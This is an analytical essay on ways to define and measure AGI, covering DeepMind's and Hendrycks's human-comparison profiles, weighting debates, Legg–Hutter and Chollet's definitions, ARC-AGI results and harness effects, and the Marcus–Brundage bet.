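*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper focused on testing, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and how far to trust it), and executive functions such as planning and controlling impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

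The proposed test has three steps. Researchers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, in various formats, including some that are easy for people but hard for machines. The tasks stay secret so that developers can't train systems on them, and an independent body checks both the tasks and the results. The researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they estimate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and how uncertain each estimate is.

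This produces a profile of ten percentages and no total, so nobody has to choose weights. Anyone who wants a verdict still needs a rule for reading the profile, and the obvious rules are stricter than they sound. Suppose a system scores just above the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues write that it would match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. But if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be in the lower half for all ten, and everyone else would beat the machine at something. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be in the lower half for all ten. The same share would be in the upper half for all ten and so pass the test themselves.

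Another problem is that a system could beat 99 per cent of the sample in every faculty and still fall short of the most capable people, because a sample of a few thousand is unlikely to include anyone who could have discovered general relativity. The method therefore cannot test the standard for AGI set by Hassabis, who heads the company where Burnell and colleagues work. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system with such a high score would need further scrutiny.

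As of March 2026, DeepMind had drawn profiles only for imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on the competition site Kaggle to fill these gaps.

### A theory of how people differ

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a "well-educated adult". To decide what that involves, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now draw on.

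Psychologists arrived at the theory through factor analysis. They gave large numbers of people dozens of short tests and looked for scores that rose and fell together. If people with large vocabularies usually also know a lot of history, but are only slightly better than others at picturing a rotated shape, then vocabulary and history belong to one group and rotation to another. The theory has three layers: more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities that group them in the middle, and the g factor at the top.

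*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version of the map with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical and sensory ones, such as dexterity and smell, and made ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, to give priority to breadth.

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. One question about what other people know is whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The adaptation point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out the rule for sorting cards when told only "right" or "wrong". To test long-term storage, a user might ask the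 system to summarise the ending of a novel they showed it the day before.

These are descriptions of tasks, with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this approach will last longer than a fixed set of questions, which developers can train on. They advise graders to rephrase questions in case the system has seen them before, and warn that solving the printed examples does not prove that a system has the ability being tested.

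| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

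OpenAI released GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4, so the score rose by roughly a point a month. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years. But 23 of them are in storage, retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. Neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

The total would also miss some progress. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra could not score higher there, despite its near-perfect results on research-level problems a year later. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone could grade Astra by the same method, and the result would be a better basis for an argument with Brockman than most of what people wrote in September.

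### Adding up the domains

Two systems can have the same total score but very different abilities. Suppose a system called Steady gets 60 per cent in every domain. Another, Spiky, gets 100 per cent in knowledge, in reading and writing, and in mathematics, 80 in reasoning, 60 in working memory, 10 in memory storage, 40 each in retrieval, vision and hearing, and 30 in speed. Both average 60. Spiky would write a better legal brief, but by the next morning it would have lost most of what it had learned about the client.

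| How the domains count | Steady | Spiky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All equally | 60 | 60 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at 20% each; the rest share 40% | 60 | 77 |
| Memory storage at 30%; the rest share 70% | 60 | 49 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 60 | 50 |
| Lowest domain only | 60 | 10 |

Steady scores 60 under any sensible average because all its individual scores are 60. Spiky can finish 17 points ahead or 50 behind, depending on the averaging method.

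Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a plain average is too forgiving, because it lets brilliance in one domain make up for having nothing in another. His alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. If the domain scores are *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the result is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes more negative, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages those. His method lowers GPT-5's score from an earlier total of 58 to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

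Fourati is right that averages hide gaps, but his figure of 24 depends heavily on how he treats zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with what is in effect a millionth of full marks. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If he had used 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would be about 39 and his final figure about 36, though no test of memory could reliably distinguish 1 per cent from a millionth. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores on some difficult reasoning tests, including one on which the strongest version got about 18 per cent. But there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match, and on an easier test GPT-5 would have scored close to 58.

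Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede that an average can hide a serious weakness. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they warn that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia". They give the total for convenience and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

Setting the overall score by the weakest domain is not obviously better. It would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable. It can also score people strangely. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953 and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he later scored above average on a standard intelligence test. This rule would put him close to zero, while a plain average would barely reflect his memory loss.

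### Who chooses the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices. With equal weights, the score also depends on how they divide the domains. In the list of 16 broad abilities, long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If the two shared one domain in this test, GPT-5 would average 61 over nine domains instead of 57 over ten. Newer versions of the theory separate them, so the split is defensible.

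*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses only five domains and gives half the weight to sensing and movement, on the grounds that human thought depends on having a body. A chatbot with full marks in the four mental domains and none in the physical one would therefore score 50 per cent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions, separates the theory of human abilities from its use in scoring AI. Psychologists settled on the broad abilities long before anyone wanted to evaluate chatbots, so a developer cannot quietly drop the domains in which its model does badly. But decisions about how to adapt the tests, set the weights and certify the results came later and were made with AI in mind, and the audit concludes that they should be disclosed.

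Still, the weights matter less than the argument about them suggests. They don't affect the ranking of GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. They also don't affect which machines count as AGI, because the definition requires 100 points, and a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 under any weights. Fourati's formula gives the same result. The weights do matter when somebody says that AI is more than halfway to AGI, or decides that a score of 90 is close enough.

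### Tests made for people

A more basic worry is that the tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. The theory behind them relies on factor analysis, which describes how people differ from one another, not what a mind needs. Nearly everyone has two legs, so a study of why some people run faster than others would find that having legs explains almost none of the difference. Similarly, the theory could omit an ability that all healthy adults share, because it doesn't explain differences in their scores, and a machine might lack that ability and still get full marks.

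A person's test score also tells us about abilities the test doesn't measure, because some abilities are closely related in people. Someone who can remember a list of words and rearrange it in their head probably reasons well too. But GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. A model can look back at the list at any time because the words are still in its input, so the task may not have tested the ability that is linked to reasoning in people.

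Speed is also a doubtful case, because it depends partly on hardware and the network. Burnell and colleagues left it off their list of faculties for that reason, although they still want people to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10 points, some of them for simple reaction time, so a company could raise its model's AGI score by buying faster chips, without changing the model.

Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that psychologists' tests might be unsuitable for computers and that researchers should check this first. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow tests make it harder for a system to use a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. They also cite studies in which the abilities of AI systems rose together with the computing power used in training, which suggests that machines may have something like a general factor. It doesn't show that the ten domains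 are the right ones underneath it. To find that out, researchers could give the whole battery to several hundred different models and see whether the scores fall into the same groups as people's do. (They would also have to allow for the fact that many models learn from much the same text.)

Even if the tests did carry over perfectly, Chollet would object that most of them measure skills a developer can train for.

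### Notebooks and search engines

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, but people who use such models work around this by putting a whole project into the context window, the text the model can consult while it works, or by letting the model keep notes. When a model is unreliable about facts, they let it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. A large context window is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and the researchers doubt it will be enough for work that builds up over weeks. Search can find a published fact, but it can't replace remembering what a colleague said a few days ago.

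Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a model tested alone may behave quite differently from the product people use. They acknowledge that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and that a system that looks up the date of a battle shows it can search but gives no evidence about its memory. At a minimum, they would require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

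Astra's two scores on the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on the way a harness, the software around a model, handles memory. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, and memory handling was the main difference between them. According to ARC Prize, the first harness let the model carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. The second preserved the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long sessions so that it could reuse earlier work. The second also cost less to run, at about 19,000 dollars against 26,000.

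Whether a tool fills a gap in ability or hides it depends on the purpose of the test. A man with amnesia who writes everything down may manage his affairs well. His bank has no reason to care how he remembers his appointments, but his neurologist would be wrong to record that his memory had recovered. Testers could serve both purposes by publishing two profiles of a machine, one with tools and one without. If the memory storage scores differed greatly, an employer could see how much the machine relies on tools to remember.

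### Which adult?

The three proposals also compare machines with different groups of people. DeepMind used adults skilled at each task in 2023, and a cross-section of adults who had finished secondary school in 2026. A system could beat the median person in all ten faculties and still not be a Competent AGI by the 2023 standard, because the median person lacks the skills of a translator or a tax adviser. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult", but they explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a university degree does not guarantee.

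Few graduates have all the knowledge the test covers. Its examples include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and an integral that most people forget soon after the exam. An adult who has forgotten all their calculus loses 2 points, and one who can't keep a beat or spot a wrong note loses up to 2. A deaf adult could lose all 10 points for hearing and 2 for working memory with sound, which leaves at most 88, but that score wouldn't mean she lacks general intelligence. One task under visual processing is to generate a short video of somebody typing, which no person can do without equipment.

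Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and that people from other cultures would need different ones. They also stress that they are describing human-level AI, which does not have to be capable of running the economy. They use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, and "Recursive AI" for AI that carries out the whole of AI research without people. Either might arrive before a machine scores 100. A government worried about unemployment should therefore watch for Replacement AI, even if the AGI score stays at 80 because machines lack abilities such as a sense of rhythm.

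The 33 signatories include Gary Marcus, who is skeptical of the claims made for large language models, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could soon become dangerous. People with such different expectations agreed on a list of tasks, and anyone who accepts the list can use it to check a claim like Huang's. The list works best for systems that score far below 100. Suppose two careful graders disagree about ten items worth a point each, and each grader is equally likely to be the stricter one on any item. Their totals will typically differ by about three points, which hardly matters when they are comparing 27 with 57, but if one gives a system 100 and the other gives it 97, they disagree about whether it is AGI.

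## ARC-AGI: intelligence defined as efficient learning

A test based on a map of human abilities will reflect human peculiarities, for example by giving points for keeping a beat. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence that does not mention people. It is exact, but nobody can use it to score a machine. In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and he turned his definition into a series of puzzles that anyone can try. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on the latest puzzles, but Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, did not call it AGI.

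### A formula nobody can calculate

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* describes intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula makes this exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. π is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next, given everything it has seen so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million. An agent that was excellent at noughts and crosses but could not run a hospital would therefore score almost as high as one that could do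 both.

The main obstacle to calculating the result is K. To confirm that you had found the shortest program for an environment, you would have to run every shorter program and check that none produces it. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. K also depends on the language the programs are written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, there is a choice of language that gives it close to the highest possible score.

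Some researchers have tried to turn the idea into a test that can be run. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which the AGI Society lists among the proposed tests of AGI, uses program-generated interactive environments and can assess agents of very different speeds. But even a perfect estimate of Υ would not settle what score a machine needs to count as an AGI.

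### Two ways to learn a card game

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards an agent for its results, however it came by them. Chollet wanted to allow for the help a system had received. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* sums up his measure as a question, "how quickly can you learn new skills?", but the full version has several parts. Leaving out some weights, it is the average, over a range of tasks, of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

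Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system practised on. Priors are the useful knowledge the system started with, and experience is the useful information it took in while learning.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game, and each ends up winning 80 per cent of its games. The first started with 10 useful pieces of information, such as the idea that one card can beat another, and picked up 40 more by playing. The designers of the second gave it 150 pieces of information about similar games, and it picked up 50 more by playing. If the generalisation difficulty is 1 for both, the first scores 80/50, or 1.6, and the second scores 80/200, or 0.4. The first is four times as intelligent by this measure, although a spectator couldn't tell them apart. The first would still be twice as intelligent if it won only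 40 per cent of its games. If the second had practised on near copies of the final game, its generalisation difficulty would be lower and so would its score.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his exact score can't be calculated either. To get around this, he wrote puzzles that keep the other quantities roughly the same for everyone. Each puzzle is new, so practice on earlier ones should help little, and each comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. To limit priors, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. A score on the puzzles can then serve as a proxy for efficiency.

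### Three generations of puzzles

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, came out with Chollet's paper in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to drop each block until it lands on something. A puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Two people tried the private set and scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

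Chollet designed ARC-AGI to expose systems that had memorised a great deal but could not adapt, and for years it did. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the winning score was 53.5 per cent, from a method that further trains a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. In the announcement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

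ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but harder rules. A puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence, or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. People take about five minutes per puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. o3, which had done so well on the first test, got 3 per cent. By December 2025 the best scores depended heavily on spending per puzzle. ARC Prize reported 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle for the winner of its competition, 37.6 per cent at $2.20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent at about $30 for a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

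A year later, high scores cost far less to achieve. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in that year's competition, whose entries have to run offline, and that the winner scored 91.25 per cent. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), a competitor, describes reaching 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard with a freely available Qwen model, four modest chips and twelve hours.

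The table shows how OpenAI's models did on the three tests. The figures come from Chollet's announcement, Faisal, and ARC Prize's *Results*. The ARC-AGI-3 figures are from the standard harness.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% | | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
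| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |

By early 2026 ARC Prize no longer trusted high scores on the first two tests. Its paper on the third, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The model would then need much less ability to adapt to score well. One piece of evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. When ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, the model matched numbers to colours in its reasoning exactly as the ARC puzzles do.

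### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. ARC Prize wanted to expose systems that reason well about a problem they are given, but can't explore, choose a goal and correct a plan as they go. It made only 25 games public and kept 110 private, and made the private ones different in kind so that practice on the public games would help less.

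A machine's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person. If the person finishes in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)². A machine that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent, though in practice ARC Prize stops the machine at five times as many. Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes finish the first one by luck.

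ARC Prize correctly says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. The "typical person" in the formula is the median among those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect the comparison. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

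When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Astra scored at least 62.7 per cent in September. It took less than six months for a machine to do well on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1.

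### Which number describes Astra?

In July 2026, before Astra came out, OpenAI objected to the way ARC Prize tested its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

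ARC Prize then tested Astra on 55 private games, both with its standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's method of retaining reasoning and summarising old material. It published results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown below with costs rounded.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
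| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest setting, "none", than without it at the highest. At "none" there should be little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain at that setting presumably came from better handling of long sessions. The 99.9 per cent run cost about 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly 13 dollars per game they attempted.

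The comparison with people also comes from the run that used the adapter. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Astra's score of 62.7 per cent comes from a different run, so combining it with the 96 per cent figure is misleading.

OpenAI advertised the 99.9 per cent on its launch page. The Next Web ran a sceptical article titled *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but the 62.7 per cent came from a harness too. A model can't play a game without software to show it the screen, pass on its moves, and keep or discard its reasoning, so no run tests the model by itself.

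ARC Prize originally had a good reason to be strict. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. The harness included strategies that people had worked out for games like the first one, so the score partly reflected their work. The adapter contains nothing about the games and keeps what the model itself worked out, much as a human player remembers why she pressed the last button. That makes 99.9 per cent the fairer figure for a comparison with people. To get a human score comparable to the 62.7 per cent, researchers could run a relay in which each person makes one move and leaves notes for the next, and I suspect most teams would do badly.

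The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and the choice of harness can change the ranking. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 led by 81.2 per cent to 70.3. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement, but it is stricter than any condition ARC Prize set for its human testers.

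### What the action count leaves out

Even a score of 99.9 per cent is weaker evidence of efficient learning than it seems, because the benchmark counts only a player's actions. ARC Prize's paper acknowledges that players also use time and computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking therefore doesn't lower the score. A machine could consider a million plans between two moves and score as well as one that found the answer immediately. In a separate trial, Astra was allowed to write and run code. It wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. This was more than brute force, because Astra still had to discover the rules before it could program them. But the human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats that trial as a test of the model and its tools together.

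The larger omission is training, because Chollet's definition puts useful experience in the denominator and Astra's experience includes everything OpenAI trained it on, while ARC-AGI-3 starts counting at the first move. That training would give Astra no advantage if the games depended only on core knowledge. But ARC Prize concluded that training had undermined its first two tests, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to the puzzles. Astra has shown that it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but this doesn't establish that it learns as efficiently as people by Chollet's full measure. Joscha Bach, who complains about how much text these systems are trained on, would say that it plainly learns less efficiently.

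### Moving the goalposts

Some people suspect that critics of AI will raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Forrester accused people who rejected the claims about Astra of "moving the goalposts of AGI". ARC Prize is an obvious target for the same charge, because it has had three tests in seven years and a fourth is on the way.

The case against this approach has some merit. In 2019 Chollet argued that ARC could measure a humanlike form of general intelligence and allow a fair comparison between machines and people. In 2024 ARC Prize said that solving ARC was on the critical path to AGI. Machines now score 98.5 per cent on that test, slightly more than either of the two people who tried the private set, and Chollet has responded by writing harder tests.

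In its defence, ARC Prize has often said in advance that passing its tests would not prove a system is AGI. In January 2025, before it released the second test, ARC Prize (2025) described its aim as closing the gap between what people find easy and what AI finds hard, and promised further versions. It gave a similar warning when it launched the third. The reasoning, which *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives for the second test, is that failure shows a system is not AGI but success does not show that it is. Driving tests work the same way. Somebody who fails the written test isn't ready to drive, but passing it doesn't show that they are, and nobody accuses the examiners of moving the goalposts when they also require a road test. The accusation would be fair if the examiners had promised a licence for passing the written test alone.

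A new test is also easier to defend if its maker can point to a fault in the old one that others can check. Gemini's colours are evidence of that kind. "It passed, so the test must have been too easy" is not, because people could use it to explain away any result. A critic who predicts that machines will fail, and doesn't change their opinion at all when the machines succeed, makes the same mistake. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is AGI, that any AGI would pass the test, and that half of all lesser systems would pass too. A pass should raise your estimate to 33 per cent. If you thought that only a tenth of lesser systems would pass, it should rise to 71 per cent. A pass need not be proof, but it is evidence unless you already believed that every lesser system would pass.

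Chollet does fairly well by this standard. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and moved his AGI forecast earlier. ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to keep needing far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the success "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that its games, which have fixed rules and definite endings, are much simpler than the real world.

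People can also lower the standard for AGI after it has been set. ARC Prize warned in March that a perfect score on its test would not prove AGI, so anyone who cited a score of 99.9 per cent as proof in September was lowering the standard.

The one-way reasoning assumes that failure is decisive, a weakness neither side has made much of. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when OpenAI changed two settings, so some of its failure was due to the harness. For some games, as many as eight of the ten human testers may have failed to finish, though nobody doubts their general intelligence. A low score can count against AGI only if the conditions were fair and nearly all people would do better.

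### What Chollet would accept

In his December 2024 account of o3, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new ARC test is an attempt to create such tasks, and by this standard AI's failure on them shows that AGI has not arrived. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize making the same point at the preview of the third test: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

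This answer is better than most because it describes a result that would change his mind, but it doesn't specify how hard anyone has to look. An ingenious puzzle-maker may always find something that a child can do and a given machine can't, just as intelligent people still fall for optical illusions. ARC Prize could make the standard more exact with the methods it already has. Its game studio tested 414 candidate environments on members of the public. ARC Prize could build several hundred more, keep those that most people can finish, and publish the share that the best machine can't. If it announced beforehand that a share below, say, 1 per cent would count as AGI, nobody could accuse it of changing the standard later.

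Faisal reports that the fourth test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will concern the "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize will still be following Chollet's standard if ordinary volunteers can do these tasks in an afternoon. But if only unusually inventive people can do them, a machine that fails will be failing at something most people can't do either, and ARC Prize will have moved to a standard much closer to Hassabis's.

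## Bets, forecasts and surveys that fix the criteria in advance

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on how many of ten listed tasks AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress, while Marcus was sceptical of generative AI. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed in advance that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI.

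These odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put his chance at 17 per cent (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). At that chance, he would lose about 16,000 dollars on average, though both men promised to donate whoever won, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Bets like this are rare because they need two willing people. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made a much larger offer and got no reply.

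### Ten tasks, eight passes

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the bet. They can consult anyone and take months to decide. They should ask whether a task is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The table gives the tasks in shortened form, with a rough assessment of each.

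| Task | Who can do it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | ordinary adults | probably feasible, little direct evidence |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | ordinary adults | probably feasible, little direct evidence |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | ordinary adults | accuracy uncertain |
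| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | ordinary adults | met for simple games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | experts | probably feasible with automatic checks |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | experts | close, reliability uncertain |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | the most proficient people | no clear case |
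| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | the most proficient people | no clear case |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | the most proficient people | arguable |
| 10. Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | the most proficient people | probably met |

The evidence is strongest for the tenth task. As the AGI Society noted, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is harder than most problems the judges would set. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is evidence for the fourth task, but those games pause while the player thinks, and most video games don't. METR's tests suggest that AI can do a week's programming, though perhaps only half the time, and the bet requires reliably bug-free code. The million-dollar budget helps here because it pays for a lot of testing and rewriting.

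Marcus is stricter. On the day OpenAI released Astra, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see Astra try. A few days later, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reported that Marcus credited Astra with one or two of them.

Even if the judges accept tasks 1 to 6 and task 10, Brundage has only seven and needs at least one of the other three, which have the vaguest wording. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes solution, and the bet does not require a system to be on sale. But the solution may not count as a "Nobel-calibre" discovery, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and answering a famous old question is not obviously "paradigm-shifting". Two careful judges could agree about everything the model did and still vote differently, so the bet may depend on the sort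 of borderline case it was meant to avoid.

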